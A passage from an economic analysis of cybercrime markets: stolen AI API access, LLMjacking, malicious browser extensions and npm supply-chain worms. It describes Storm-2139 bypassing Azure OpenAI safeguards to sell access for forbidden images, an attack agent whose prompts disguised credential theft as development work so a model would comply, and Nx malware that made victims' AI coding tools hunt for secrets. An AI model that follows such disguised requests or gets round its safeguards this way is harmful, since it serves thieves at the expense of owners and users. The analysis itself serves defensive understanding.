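Another group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, sold a more specialised product. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, its members collected customers' credentials from public sources and used them to enter accounts on AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. They then bypassed the safeguards and sold access, with instructions for making forbidden images such as sexual pictures of celebrities.

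Microsoft divides the Storm-2139 network into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels; and users, who made the images. Pillar, however, describes a single operator who both tested the access and sold it. Storm-2139's customers were also paying for access without safeguards, which no legitimate seller offered, so the group had less need to undercut Microsoft.

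Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a Virginia federal court in December 2024. The court let it seize a website the group depended on, and the filing also helped it learn who was involved. In February 2025, Microsoft named people in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam (Claims Journal, 2025). It had also identified two in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal cases.

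The lawsuit seems to have damaged trust inside the group. When the court unsealed the papers in January, members speculated about each other's identities, and several suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. Some also published the lawyers' personal details. One email described a proxy with more than 3,500 users and a scheme that might be stealing millions from Azure. Its writer was accusing other people, so the figures may be exaggerated, but they are the best available indication of the group's size.

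In the profit model, the seizure made the group pay part of its fixed cost *F* again, and naming defendants made arrest more likely. Neither affected the supply of keys, because customers still publish their credentials by accident. Microsoft says that its court actions generally force criminals to rebuild at greater risk and expense, but also that adversaries adapt. It gives no figures for sales of stolen Azure access before and after the lawsuit.

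### An attack agent on borrowed models

Thieves can also use the access themselves. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three operators who connected hacking tools to its decoy servers between March and May 2026, and Sysdig saw a similar case in June. The most elaborate case became public in October.

The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. In the summer, the operators of an attack agent sent it their full instructions, expecting a real model to carry them out. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, reports that the agent was to run for up to 100,000 steps without human approval, finding exposed models and other weak systems, breaking in, stealing databases and credentials, and installing programs that mine cryptocurrency.

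The exposed model was meant to do the planning while the mining ran on other victims' machines. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, adds that the request defined about 74 tools and described reading keys and configuration files as ordinary development work, so that a commercial model would cooperate. A day later, a request from a different address asked the decoy to decode a script that installed a Monero cryptocurrency miner, apparently on servers for cameras. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the same operators sent both requests.

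Symantec's decoy never ran any of the tools, so the case shows only what the operators wanted. Free access makes less lucrative attacks profitable. If each step costs the owner of a gateway 2 cents, which is a guess, a full run costs $2,000. An attacker who had to pay for it would need to earn more than that from the miners and stolen data, while an attacker using a stranger's gateway would profit from a run that earned $50. Florêncio and Herley's argument that most possible attacks never happen depends on attackers paying their own costs, and LLMjacking removes one of the larger ones.

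### The victim's bill and the seller's price

Thieves who resell access rarely get full price. The table shows what buyers pay for usage that would cost $1,000 at the provider's list price. The last column assumes all of the access was stolen and a victim paid list price for it.

| Seller | Discount | Buyer pays | Victim's bill per $1 of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| silver.inc, in Cohen and Fogel | 40–60% | $400–600 | $1.67–2.50 |
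| A reseller in China, in 元变量 | about 70% | about $300 | about $3.33 |
| The cheapest Chinese relay, in Lenhard | 97.8% | $22 | about $45 |

A relay is a service that forwards its customers' requests to AI models through accounts it controls. American companies ban the use of their leading models in China, and relays get around the ban. The Chinese figures come from 元变量's *5毛钱“畅用”1亿额度，揭秘token灰产惊人内幕* (2026), a Chinese business report, and from Lenhard's *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (2026). One package in Lenhard's article offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. That is about $60, or under 2 cents for each dollar of credit. (The article gives the rate as 13 cents, apparently because it treats yuan as dollars.)

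The assumption behind the last column is too strong for the relays, because much of the access they sell isn't stolen from a paying customer. Lenhard lists accounts registered in bulk to collect free credit, stolen payment cards, and customers who use a service and then reverse the payment. Tech星球's *倒卖Token，隐秘的中转站生意有多暴利* describes resellers who split each subscription they buy among 20 people, and employees who secretly resell their company's access. In these cases the AI company or a card issuer may bear the loss, which is probably well below list price because serving a request presumably costs the AI company less than it charges.

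Stolen access is so cheap partly because it competes with access from these other sources. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies 513 open-source projects that turn free access to chatbots and coding tools into a general-purpose service, 93% of them created in 2026. Tech星球 reports that resellers could make margins above 50% until a price war drove many small ones out. The reseller in 元变量's article moved from one grey market to another, having worked as a loan broker until new lending rules hurt that business.

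Buyers also won't pay close to list price, because they may receive a cheaper model than the one advertised or lose access the next day. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines discounted services that mislead customers about which model they are getting. The thief can accept a low offer, having paid almost nothing for the key, and has to sell before the owner cancels it. Tech星球 puts the commission for agents who find customers at 20% to 40%, so the thief may not keep all of the low price.

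Sometimes the thief's revenue comes closer to the owner's loss or even exceeds it. 元变量 reports that sellers may supply the same key to several buyers, who then compete for its allowance. Suppose a key has a $100 spending limit and a thief sells it to five people for $30 each. The thief earns $150 and the owner loses $100. The buyers expected $500 of access between them but get only $100, so together they lose $50.

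### Spending caps and key limits

Without a spending cap, the owner's loss depends on how fast the thief's customers spend and how long the owner takes to notice. In *Who Are the Token Brokers?* (Lenhard, 2026), a broker claims to have an account that can spend $100,000 a day. The broker may be exaggerating and the account may not be stolen, but the claim suggests how much a large company's account can allow. If thieves spent at that rate for the 60 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning, the bill would be $250,000. Reselling the access at half price would bring in $125,000, though most sellers probably couldn't find enough buyers in a weekend.

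A cap of $200 a day would limit the same weekend theft to $800, because the theft spans four calendar days. The thief would earn at most $400. The cap has to block further spending, because an email alert sent on Friday night does nothing until somebody reads it.

Spending caps protect owners more than they deter thieves. If a script can find and check a key for 5 cents, a key with $20 left is worth stealing even for a thief who sells at 97.8% off and gets 44 cents. But caps mean the thief needs many more keys. At half price, earning $1,000 takes one key with $2,000 left, or 100 keys capped at $20. In the logs that Okta examined, one machine in 245 held a working AI key, so 100 keys would take about 24,500 infected machines. At the 10 to 18 cents per machine that Herley cites, those would cost $2,450 to $4,410, and the thief would have to sell other data from the machines to make up the difference.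 Caps would hurt thieves less when they use keys that developers publish by accident, because those are cheaper to collect.

A cap also lets a thief or vandal stop the owner's work by using up the allowance. Owners can limit this damage by giving each project its own key with a small cap, so that one theft stops only one project. Where the provider allows it, they can also restrict a key to certain models or to the company's own network addresses. A key that works only from the owner's servers has almost no resale value, and a key that expires within hours leaves a thief little time to sell it.

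These limits don't help the owner of an exposed Ollama server, who has no bill to cap. Cohen and Fogel's main advice is to require a login on every AI server, which they say stops opportunistic operations such as silver.inc. For AI services that have to stay public, they recommend rate limits and usage caps to make the server less attractive than other targets. That makes sense for one owner, but a thief loses very little by moving on when so many other servers are exposed.

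## Browser extensions: buying and hijacking an audience

For years, criminals have built, bought and stolen browser extensions with several hundred thousand users. These are much harder to replace than an exposed AI server, since a thief who loses one server can find another within hours. An extension updates itself, so whoever controls it can put new code into every user's browser without persuading anyone to click. It keeps the permissions people granted when they installed it, which often include reading every page they open. It also has good reviews and, in many cases, a "Featured" badge from Google or Microsoft.

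In the profit model from the first section, a malicious skill starts with no installs and gains *r* a day. An established extension starts with its whole audience. If it costs *K* to get, has *A* users and earns *w* per user per day, then:

Break-even time = K / (A·w)

### Building an audience and waiting

Koi Security, which later exposed ClawHavoc, gave the name ShadyPanda to the operator of a large group of Chrome and Edge extensions. Koi's first report, which The Hacker News (2025) summarised in December, describes a seven-year campaign with 4.3 million installs.

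In 2023 the operator had 145 extensions, mostly wallpaper and productivity tools, that added tracking codes when users visited eBay, Booking.com or Amazon, which earned it a commission on their purchases. In early 2024 it began redirecting users' searches and selling the queries. Then, in mid-2024, it sent a malicious update to five extensions, three of which had been legitimate for years. Google had verified one of the five, Clean Master. After the update, each extension checked a server every hour for new code and ran it with full access to the browser.

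These five extensions, the standard example of criminal patience, had only 300,000 installs, or 7% of the total. About 4 million came from five other extensions that the same publisher put on the Edge store around 2023, including 3 million from a new-tab page called WeTab. The Edge extensions recorded users' browsing, searches and mouse clicks. If the installs were real, most of the audience took far less than seven years to build, but The Hacker News notes that the operator may have inflated the counts.

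On 30 December Koi raised the total to 5.6 million users after linking more than 100 further extensions to the group. Only nine of these were actively malicious. Koi describes more than 85 others as "sleepers", which are clean now but could turn malicious with one update, so the 5.6 million "victims" include people whose extension has never been malicious. Koi found the new extensions by starting from two web domains that supplied ordinary features such as weather widgets. That is weaker evidence of a common owner than a shared server for stolen data, because an honest developer might also use somebody else's weather widget. However, some of the new extensions connected to servers that Koi already knew from other attacks.

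One of the active extensions waited three days before fetching any malicious code, then ran it on only about 10% of page loads. This makes the code harder for a reviewer to catch, but if income depends on page loads, the operator gives up about 90% of it and the extension has to survive about ten times as long to earn the same amount.

Nobody has published what ShadyPanda earned or spent. If maintaining the five older extensions took two days a month for six years at $200 a day, the labour would have cost $28,800, or just under 10 cents per install, but all three inputs are guesses. Microsoft later told Tom's Guide (*Over 4 million users hit with spyware*) that it had removed from its store every extension identified as malicious.

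### Buying one from its developer

Buying an extension gives an attacker an existing audience without the wait to build one. Many popular extensions belong to one person who earns little or nothing from them and whose email address is usually on the store page, so buyers can send offers directly. Oleg Anashkin, who maintains the image-enlarging extension Hover Zoom+, has published years of these offers. Changelog's *Chrome extension devs get hit up incessantly with monetization proposals* quotes Anashkin as keeping the extension because another owner might accept one. Anashkin adds that a well-paid job makes the offers easier to refuse.

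Some people who write to extension developers offer to buy the extension, and others offer to pay the developer to add their code. In *Monetization Emails to Extension Developers* (2021), a discussion on a Google forum, one developer reports routinely getting both kinds of offer. According to this developer, the added code would most likely steal users' private data or record their activity. Paying to add code is closer to renting an audience than buying one, and the original developer remains the name users trust.

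The clearest price comes from a public advertisement on Flippa, a site where people sell online businesses. The seller asks $24,999 for a Featured extension that reloads web pages automatically, and lists 61,363 and 49,299 weekly users, apparently for Chrome and Edge. The price works out at about 23 cents per user and includes the source code, website, brand and handover. Nothing suggests that the seller expects a criminal buyer.

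Amit Agarwal's sale suggests a similar range. In Digital Inspiration's *I Sold a Chrome Extension but it was a bad decision*, Agarwal describes accepting a four-figure offer for a small tool he had written for the news reader Feedly. The tool had more than 30,000 users, so the price was somewhere between 3 and 33 cents per user. The new owner soon added advertising, and Google eventually removed the extension.

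These prices overlap with the 10 to 18 cents per infected machine that Herley cites from older criminal markets. An extension gives its buyer control of only the browser, but the buyer acquires the extension legally, and its users have no reason to look for an infection. The purchase is also weak evidence of bad intent, since an honest software company would make the same offer.

A buyer can still lose the investment before it earns anything. In July 2026 Google and Microsoft removed ModHeader, which had more than 1.6 million installs, after the security firm Stripe OLT found hidden code for collecting browsing history. ThaiCERT's *Google and Microsoft Remove ModHeader Extension* (2026) reports that the code was switched off, with no evidence it had sent any data. At 23 cents per install, an audience of that size would be worth about $370,000.

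### Taking over the developer's account

Stealing an audience costs much less than buying one. On 24 December 2024 an attacker got into the Chrome Web Store account of Cyberhaven, which sells software to stop employees leaking data. According to Cyberhaven (2024), the attacker emailed the support address on the company's store page and led an employee to a genuine Google page, where the employee gave an app called "Privacy Policy Extension" permission to manage the company's extensions.

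The attacker never learned the employee's password. The account had a second-factor check and Google's strongest protection setting, but Google didn't ask for the second factor because the employee was already logged in and was only approving an app. The attacker copied the clean extension, added malicious code and uploaded it as an update, which Google's reviewers approved.

The malicious version was active for about 25 hours, from 1:32 on 25 December to 2:50 on 26 December (UTC), according to TechRadar's *Google Chrome extensions targeted by hackers to steal user passwords*. It fetched a list of target sites from the attacker's server. When a user visited Facebook, it copied their login cookies, access token and details of any advertising accounts. It also looked for QR codes when the user clicked on a Facebook page, probably to get past login checks. Cyberhaven concluded that the attacker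 mainly wanted Facebook advertising accounts. These can hold a payment card and a spending allowance, so a thief can run advertisements at the owner's expense.

Early news reports, such as SiliconANGLE's *Hackers compromise Chrome extensions with 400,000+ users* (2024), put the audience at more than 400,000 users. Other developers received the same kind of email. Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) cites the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, which counted more than 30 other extensions that the attackers may have compromised, with over 2.6 million users. These figures are upper limits on the number of victims, because the malicious update reached only part of Cyberhaven's customer base and its code stole nothing from people who didn't use Facebook. Nobody has published the number of stolen accounts.

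The table compares the three methods, assuming that each user brings in a tenth of a cent a day and that the hijacker spends $1,000 on emails, domains and servers. I made up both figures.

| Method | Example | Users | Cost per user | Break-even time | How long the code was active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Five older ShadyPanda extensions | 300,000 | 9.6 cents (estimate) | 96 days | Up to about 17 months |
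| Buy | Page-reloading extension on Flippa | 110,662 | 22.6 cents (asking price) | 226 days | No known misuse |
| Hijack | Cyberhaven | 400,000 | 0.25 cents (estimate) | 2.5 days | 25 hours |

The hijacker has by far the lowest cost but would still lose money at this rate, because 25 hours would bring in only about $420. To profit, a hijacker has to take something valuable immediately, such as advertising accounts or crypto wallets. If one Cyberhaven user in 10,000 had an account worth $50 to the thief, the same 25 hours would bring in $2,000. Koi Security puts the theft through the Trust Wallet extension on Christmas Eve 2025 at $7 million. Someone who has built or bought an extension can make money from small commissions and sales of browsing data, and has good reason not to steal passwords, because victims would notice and the extension would lose its audience.

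### Extensions that copy AI chats

Conversations with AI models are a newer source of steady income. On 15 December 2025 Koi Security reported that eight Chrome and Edge extensions, with a combined total of just over 8 million users, were copying everything their users typed into AI chatbots and every answer. The largest was Urban VPN Proxy, a free tool for private browsing. It began copying chats after an automatic update on 9 July 2025, so people who had installed it earlier never saw the revised consent notice.

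The extension contained a separate script for each chatbot it targeted, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When a user opened one of these sites, the script replaced the browser functions that send and receive data with its own versions. It could then read each message before the page displayed it, and the extension sent a copy to Urban VPN's servers. The copying continued even when the user turned off the VPN or the "AI protection" feature, which the store page advertised as warning users about sharing personal data with chatbots.

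Urban VPN's operator is affiliated with BiScience, a data broker that turns browsing records into products, such as AdClarity, for other companies. BiScience also offers code that other extension developers can add to collect and sell their users' data. Urban VPN's privacy policy allows it to disclose AI prompts for "marketing analytics purposes". The likely customers are therefore advertisers and market researchers, though nobody has named one or published a price for chats. If the chats earned a tenth of a cent per user per day, they would have brought in about $1.3 million in the 159 days between the update and Koi's report.

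Unlike infostealer operators, Urban VPN disclosed its data collection, though only deep in its policy. According to CyberInsider, the company also says it filters out personal details and does not try to identify users. However, the store page stated that user data was not sold to third parties outside approved uses, and Google forbids extension developers to pass user data to brokers. Google had nevertheless given the extension a Featured badge, and it was still in the store when Koi published its report.

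Other extensions pose as the AI service itself. DomainTools' *Deceptive Browser Extensions within the Google Store* describes fake tools with names such as "DeepSeek AI", some of which sent chat histories to their makers' servers. The method has also spread to code editors. In January 2026 Koi Security reported on AI add-ons that leaked code from 1.5 million developers. An assistant is a good disguise because users expect it to send what they type to a server, so the traffic doesn't look suspicious.

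The attackers behind the Cyberhaven hijack may also have wanted chats. On a few customers' machines, the malicious extension had downloaded a list of ChatGPT addresses instead of Facebook ones. That version couldn't send data, and Cyberhaven's *Additional data recently discovered via telemetry gathered by our 24.10.6 extension* (2025) suggests that the list came from another hijacked extension in the same campaign. The company puts the share of affected machines at 0.0002%, which is less than one machine in 400,000, but it probably meant a fraction of 0.0002, or at most 80 machines.

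Buyers are harder to identify when the data come from business meetings. Koi links ShadyPanda's operator to 18 extensions that had 2.2 million users and collected meeting links, passwords, and the names and employers of webinar speakers. Koi calls this corporate espionage, and some of the data would be useful to a spy, but a sales team would also pay for a list of who attends which webinar. Koi documents no sale to anybody.

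### How Google's store has changed since 2012

*Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015) reports on Google's work from 2012. Google detected 9,523 malicious extensions, nearly 10% of everything that developers submitted to its store, and removed half of them within 25 minutes of their creation. Fewer than 100 escaped the early checks, but those reached more than 50 million users, or at least 500,000 each on average. Their operators mostly made money from web traffic and tracking.

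Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, found that the malicious extensions they studied had stayed in the store for an average of 380 days, which is much less encouraging. The two findings are compatible, because outside researchers never see the extensions that Google stops in the first minutes. They can study only the small remainder that got through, which does most of the damage.

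Google has since barred extensions from downloading code and running it later. Its current rules, known as Manifest V3, require an extension to include all its code in the package that Google reviews. The rule is meant to prevent methods like ShadyPanda's hourly check for new code. Microsoft (2026) plans to disable extensions built to the older standard in Edge by early 2027.

The rule would not have stopped Cyberhaven's hijacker or Urban VPN. Both put the harmful code in the package, and the hijacker downloaded only a list of target sites. Koi argues that stores check extensions when developers first submit them and then stop watching, but Google's reviewers checked and approved the malicious Cyberhaven update. Koi sells continuous monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in its explanation. Review failed in Cyberhaven's case because a reviewer couldn't tell a data-protection tool that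 reads web pages from a malicious copy that also reads them.

Google has also made hijacking harder. After the attack, Cyberhaven complained that developers couldn't sign their own extensions. In 2025 Google added an optional setting that makes the store reject any update not signed with the developer's private key. An attacker who tricks an employee into approving an app would then also need the key. The setting helps only developers who turn it on, and anyone who buys an extension gets the key with it.

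### Whether skills in 2026 resemble extensions in 2012

Liu and colleagues compare skill registries with early extension marketplaces, because both made publishing easy and did little vetting. Google's data allow a comparison with 2012, though Liu and colleagues don't name a year.

Koi found that 12% of the skills users could install from ClawHub on 1 February 2026 were malicious. Google's figure for extensions was nearly 10%, but it covered everything submitted, including what Google deleted within minutes. The larger studies of other registries found rates of 0.1% to 0.3%. Gatekeeping was also worse for skills, because some malicious ones stayed up for three months, whereas by 2012 Google was removing much of the malware in under half an hour.

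A malicious extension, like a malicious skill, needs no software flaw, although Liu and colleagues argue that this sets skills apart from older add-ons. The more important difference is that an extension is mostly confined to the browser. Liu and colleagues also point to attacks written as instructions to the agent, which have no counterpart in an extension but which few criminals have used so far.

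The comparison fails most clearly on how the attackers make money. Extension operators in 2012 needed hundreds of thousands of users because each one brought in so little. A ClawHavoc publisher could have covered a month's costs with one stolen wallet, which is closer to the Cyberhaven hijack than to the typical extension business of 2012. Extensions have been moving in the same direction. Gridinsoft's *StegoAd Edge Extensions Malware* describes 119 Edge add-ons that Microsoft removed, some with modules for stealing passwords and login sessions.

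For now, skills are also a poorer long-term investment than extensions. Browsers update extensions automatically, while a user who copied a clean skill often keeps that copy until they update it. Someone who bought a popular skill would therefore get its future installs but only part of its existing audience. The attacker who cloned Paperclip added malware after nine days. The marketplace was recording thousands of new installs a day, so there was little to gain by waiting for years. If agents start updating their skills automatically, a skill with a large audience will be worth much more to a buyer or a hijacker.

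## npm: from single hijacked packages to self-spreading worms

Like browser extensions, packages from npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, can change after people start using them. Many agent tools come from npm. When a programmer or a coding agent installs one package, npm also fetches the packages it depends on, and the ones those depend on, often hundreds in all. Many projects accept any newer compatible version, so a malicious release can reach thousands of machines within hours without anyone choosing it. A package can also contain a script that runs during installation.

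Anyone who can publish a popular package can reach a very large number of machines, but many of these are build servers, which assemble and test software for a few minutes at a time and have no browser or wallet. Attackers took several years to find a good way to make money from this access.

### One package for nothing, another for $20,000

In September 2018 somebody using the name right9ctrl got control of event-stream, a popular package for handling streams of data, after the maintainer accepted their offer to take over its upkeep. Right9ctrl then made event-stream depend on another package, flatmap-stream, which contained malicious code. Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) puts the downloads before discovery at 8 million. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*, the registry's security team learned of the code on 26 November, removed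 it and took over event-stream.

The 8 million downloads could have harmed only people who used Copay, a Bitcoin wallet. Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues explain in *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* that the code stole account details only when it ran inside Copay. Event-stream averaged about 2 million downloads a week, but right9ctrl wanted it only as a way into Copay. In the break-even formula for extensions, *K* was close to zero and *A* was the number of people using an infected Copay.

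On 5 October 2021, somebody on a Russian hacking forum offered a developer's npm account for $20,000. The seller said the account controlled a package with more than 7 million installs a week and had no two-factor authentication. Seventeen days later, attackers took over the account behind ua-parser-js, a package that identifies a visitor's browser and device, and published three malicious versions. These installed cryptocurrency miners and password stealers, according to CERT-EU's *NPM library UA-Parser-JS hijacked* (2021). Rapid7's *NPM Library (ua-parser-js) Hijacked* (2021) notes that the package's numbers match the advertisement but has no proof that the two are connected.

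The advertised price works out at 0.3 cents per weekly install, while a seller on Flippa asked 23 cents per user for a browser extension. The buyer of an npm account could expect to use it for hours rather than months. The malicious versions of ua-parser-js stayed up for about four hours, and the package's developer guessed that they had 188,000 downloads, according to The Daily Swig's *Developer moves quickly to address vulnerabilities after his account was compromised*.

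If the attackers did pay $20,000, each download cost them about 11 cents, near the bottom of Herley's range of 10 to 18 cents for an infected machine. If only one download in ten reached a computer in daily use, which is a guess, they paid over $1 per useful machine. A miner earns very little before someone removes it, so the attackers would probably have had to recover most of that cost from the passwords.

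The same attackers may have first tried a cheaper method, publishing fake packages. The Daily Swig reports an apparent link to three such packages, one of which imitated ua-parser-js. The security company Sonatype reported them to npm on 15 October, and they were gone the same day.

### Two billion downloads and less than $50

The hijack of chalk and debug in September 2025 had far greater reach and probably cost the attacker much less. The attacker registered npmjs.help, which resembles npm's real address, and three days later emailed the developer Josh Junon a warning that npm would lock accounts with outdated second-factor settings. Rekt's *The Great npm Heist That Wasn't* describes how Junon fell for it during a stressful morning. The attacker, who had probably spent less than $50 on the domain and the email, could then publish new versions of 18 packages, including chalk and debug. Programs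 of every kind use these small utilities, which together had 2.6 billion downloads a week, according to Fortuna's *The npm chalk and debug attack proves again*.

The attacker earned almost nothing. Early counts put the theft at about five cents' worth of ether and $20 of an obscure memecoin. Cointelegraph's *Largest npm attack in crypto history stole less than $50* (2025) gives a higher total, under $50, from Security Alliance, a group of crypto security researchers. That total dates from the day of the attack and later thefts may have added to it, but even 20 times as much would be only $1,000.

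The short life of the malicious versions explains part of this. According to the timeline in Harel's *npm Supply Chain Attack* (2025), they went up at 13:16 UTC on 8 September, and programmers had spotted them by about 15:20. At their average rate, the packages would be downloaded 32 million times in that period. The true number of infected downloads must be far lower, because many projects record the exact versions they use and would have kept fetching the old ones. Semgrep's *chalk, debug and color on npm compromised in new supply chain attack* (2025) reports that many of the malicious packages disappeared before they had spread widely. It also reports that the attacker hijacked a second account, which published the database package duckdb, and that the malicious duckdb versions stayed up for seven to nine hours.

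The choice of target explains more. The malicious code tried to hijack transactions from MetaMask, a crypto wallet that runs in the browser. The attacker could earn money only if a website's owner rebuilt and published the site during those two hours, and a visitor with a wallet then made a payment there and approved it without noticing the change. Most downloads go to build servers and programmers' laptops, where there was nothing for the code to steal. Right9ctrl had also wanted cryptocurrency, but had picked one wallet program in advance, and its developers had weeks to build the malicious code into it.

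Even $50 from 32 million downloads would be less than two ten-thousandths of a cent per download. Many of those downloads went to people who had cloud keys, GitHub tokens and publishing rights on the same machine, but the attacker's code did not target any of these.

### Nx and the victim's own AI tools

Two weeks earlier, on 26 August 2025, another group had targeted the same keys by publishing malicious versions of Nx, a tool that programmers use to build large projects. Nx had 4.6 million downloads a week, according to Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*. A script in the package ran on installation and collected SSH keys, GitHub and npm tokens, wallets and other secrets.

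The malicious versions were up for just over five hours, according to the security company StepSecurity. At the usual download rate, that means about 140,000 downloads. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* reports the theft of thousands of developer credentials. If the number was between 2,000 and 10,000, the attackers got one to seven credentials per hundred downloads. That is a much better return than the chalk attacker got, even though the package had a tiny fraction of the audience.

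The script also checked for a command-line AI tool (Claude, Gemini or Amazon's Q) and, if it found one, used it to help look for files that might contain secrets. An ordinary script can search only the places and patterns its author specified, while a model can recognise a password in an oddly named file. Carlini and colleagues' test on the Enron emails showed a similar advantage. In the Nx attack, the search also ran on the victim's own subscription, and security software may not flag a coding tool for reading files.

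The method fails on the many victims who have no such tool, and a model may refuse or answer in a form the script can't use. Okta and StepSecurity both treat the method as an important new step, but neither reports how many secrets only the AI tools found. The attacker who cloned Paperclip nearly a year later evidently still found a plain script good enough.

### Worms that spread through each victim's account

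The attackers behind event-stream, ua-parser-js, chalk and Nx needed publishing rights to a popular package before they could reach anyone. The Shai-Hulud worms of 2025 made getting those rights nearly effortless after the first account. Behnke (2026) outlines the cycle in *Explained*. A developer installs an infected package, and its code searches the machine for credentials, including the token that lets the developer publish on npm. The worm uses the token to add itself to the developer's own packages. Other developers install those, and the process repeats without further work by the attacker.

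The worm grows only if each infected package infects more than one other. Suppose that an infected release gets *i* installs before npm removes it, that a share *q* of those machines hold a working publishing token, and that each token opens *p* packages. Then:

New infections per infected package = i·q·p

**The numbers in this example are invented.** Each infected release gets 50 installs an hour, one machine in 100 holds a token, each token gives access to three packages, and hijacking the first account costs the attacker $1,000.

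| Time until removal | New infections per package | Infected packages after four rounds | Attacker's cost per package |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 6 | 1,555 | $0.64 |
| 2 hours | 3 | 121 | $8 |
| 1 hour | 1.5 | 13 | $76 |
| 30 minutes | 0.75 | 3 | $328 |

Removing a single hijacked package after 30 minutes instead of four hours cuts its installs to an eighth. For the worm, the same change cuts the number of infected packages about 500-fold, because each infected package then leads to fewer than one new infection on average and the worm dies out. Real growth would be slower than in the top row, because the same developers install many of the same packages, so the worm keeps reaching machines it has already stolen from. After the first alarm, npm's staff and outside researchers also remove infected releases faster. Npm has since shortened the lifetime of publishing tokens, which lowers *q*.

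### From a stolen key to $8.5 million

Stolen credentials earn a worm's operators nothing until someone uses or sells them. The clearest case of a large payoff is the theft from users of Trust Wallet, a crypto wallet that runs as a Chrome extension. The company concluded in its post-mortem, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), that the second Shai-Hulud outbreak, in November 2025, was the likely cause. The worm exposed secrets from the developers' GitHub account, which gave the attacker the extension's source code and a Chrome Web Store key. With that key, the attacker could upload a new version without going through the company's internal review.

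The attacker used the key in December, more than a month after the outbreak, and it still worked. The malicious version copied users' seed phrases, the lists of words that restore a wallet on any device. Trust Wallet puts the loss at about $8.5 million, while Koi Security's account puts it at $7 million. PCrisk's *Trust Wallet Links A Massive $8.5M Theft To Shai-Hulud 2.0* reports more than 2,500 drained wallets, so by Trust Wallet's figure the loss was an average of at most about $3,400 each.

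That is at least 170,000 times what the chalk attacker stole that day. Both attackers targeted browser wallets, but the chalk attacker's code was in packages used by unknown websites, while the other attacker's code was inside the wallet itself. Malicious code in an extension that holds the seed phrase can take funds without the user making a payment or approving anything.

The average value of a stolen credential can therefore be high even if nearly all are worthless. If the November worm collected 50,000 credentials (a guess) and only the Trust Wallet key earned anything, the average would be $170 each. But the thief has to find that key among the rest, which is the same sorting problem that sellers of infostealer logs face. It isn't clear whether the worm's author robbed the wallets or someone else obtained the key.

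### How TeamPCP got from one tool to the next

TeamPCP, the group behind most of the large attacks on developer tools in 2026, appeared in late 2025, after the original worm, and borrowed that worm's name for its own, Mini Shai-Hulud. Many reports credit TeamPCP with the original as well, which is misleading according to ramimac.me's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026), a detailed record kept by Rami McCarthy, a researcher at the cloud security company Wiz. TeamPCP may also be too loosely organized to call a group. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) quotes the Google analyst Austin Larsen, who describes a community of skilled individuals without a single operator.

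TeamPCP began with automated break-ins to badly protected cloud servers, then moved to developer tools in March 2026. The table shows one chain of thefts, based on Sophos' *Vect and TeamPCP partner for ransomware campaigns*, McCarthy's *Checkmarx Attack Chain* (2026) and a report by The Hacker News.

| Date in 2026 | What TeamPCP altered or entered | How it got in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March | Trivy, Aqua Security's tool for finding security flaws | Credentials stolen in late February, which Aqua had not fully replaced |
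| From 20 March | Dozens of npm packages, through a worm called CanisterWorm | Credentials stolen through Trivy |
| 23 March | Checkmarx's code scanner and two editor plugins | Credentials stolen through Trivy |
| 24 March | LiteLLM, a gateway to many companies' AI models | A publishing token, probably stolen through Trivy |
| 22 April | The command-line version of the password manager Bitwarden | The Checkmarx break-in |
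| 9 May | Checkmarx's plugin for Jenkins, a build system | Access left over from March |
| May | Nx Console, an add-on for the editor VS Code | An Nx developer's machine, hacked after the attack on TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries |
| 19 May | About 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories | A GitHub employee's malicious VS Code add-on |

Other victims are hard to place in one chain. McCarthy's record lists packages from Mistral AI, 323 from the charting project AntV, 32 from Red Hat and Microsoft's DurableTask package. In the last days of March, TeamPCP also published malicious versions of a Python package from the phone company Telnyx.

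Trivy, a security scanner, was an unusually good starting point because companies run it automatically on their build servers, alongside the credentials for publishing software and managing cloud accounts. The malicious version copied those credentials while still scanning normally. Build servers, which were of no use to the chalk attacker, were the most valuable machines running Trivy.

Most of the malicious releases were available for only a few hours. Aqua removed the Trivy malware within hours, Checkmarx's automated tools were dangerous for under four hours and its plugins for about 12, and LiteLLM's malicious versions were available for about three. LiteLLM has roughly 96 million downloads a month, so at most about 400,000 would have happened in those three hours. Krebs cites an analysis by the security company CloudSEK that found more than 2,500 affected organisations. Both figures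 could be right if a typical organisation's servers downloaded the package many times.

After Trivy, TeamPCP could attack several other projects at almost no extra cost because they hadn't yet replaced the credentials it had stolen. Checkmarx was the worst case. It was attacked in March and again 47 days later, in May, when TeamPCP used the plugin's description to mock the company for failing to change its secrets "again". The original Trivy theft followed the same pattern. Aqua had found the February break-in by 1 March but didn't remove all of the attackers' access, and the main attack came 18 days later.

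TeamPCP's account of that first break-in is doubtful. According to Sophos, a member told Forbes that an AI agent had tricked Aqua's service account into giving access to GitHub, but offered no details. McCarthy instead records that someone called MegaGame10418 stole the account's token on 27 February through a flaw in how the project handled outsiders' code submissions.

Some of TeamPCP's releases came with valid signed records of which build system had made them. McCarthy explains that TeamPCP had got into the projects' own release systems, which then signed the malicious code as usual, so several reports were wrong to say that it had forged the records. Such signatures make a stolen password less useful, but an attacker who controls the build system doesn't need the password.

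### Who paid for the access

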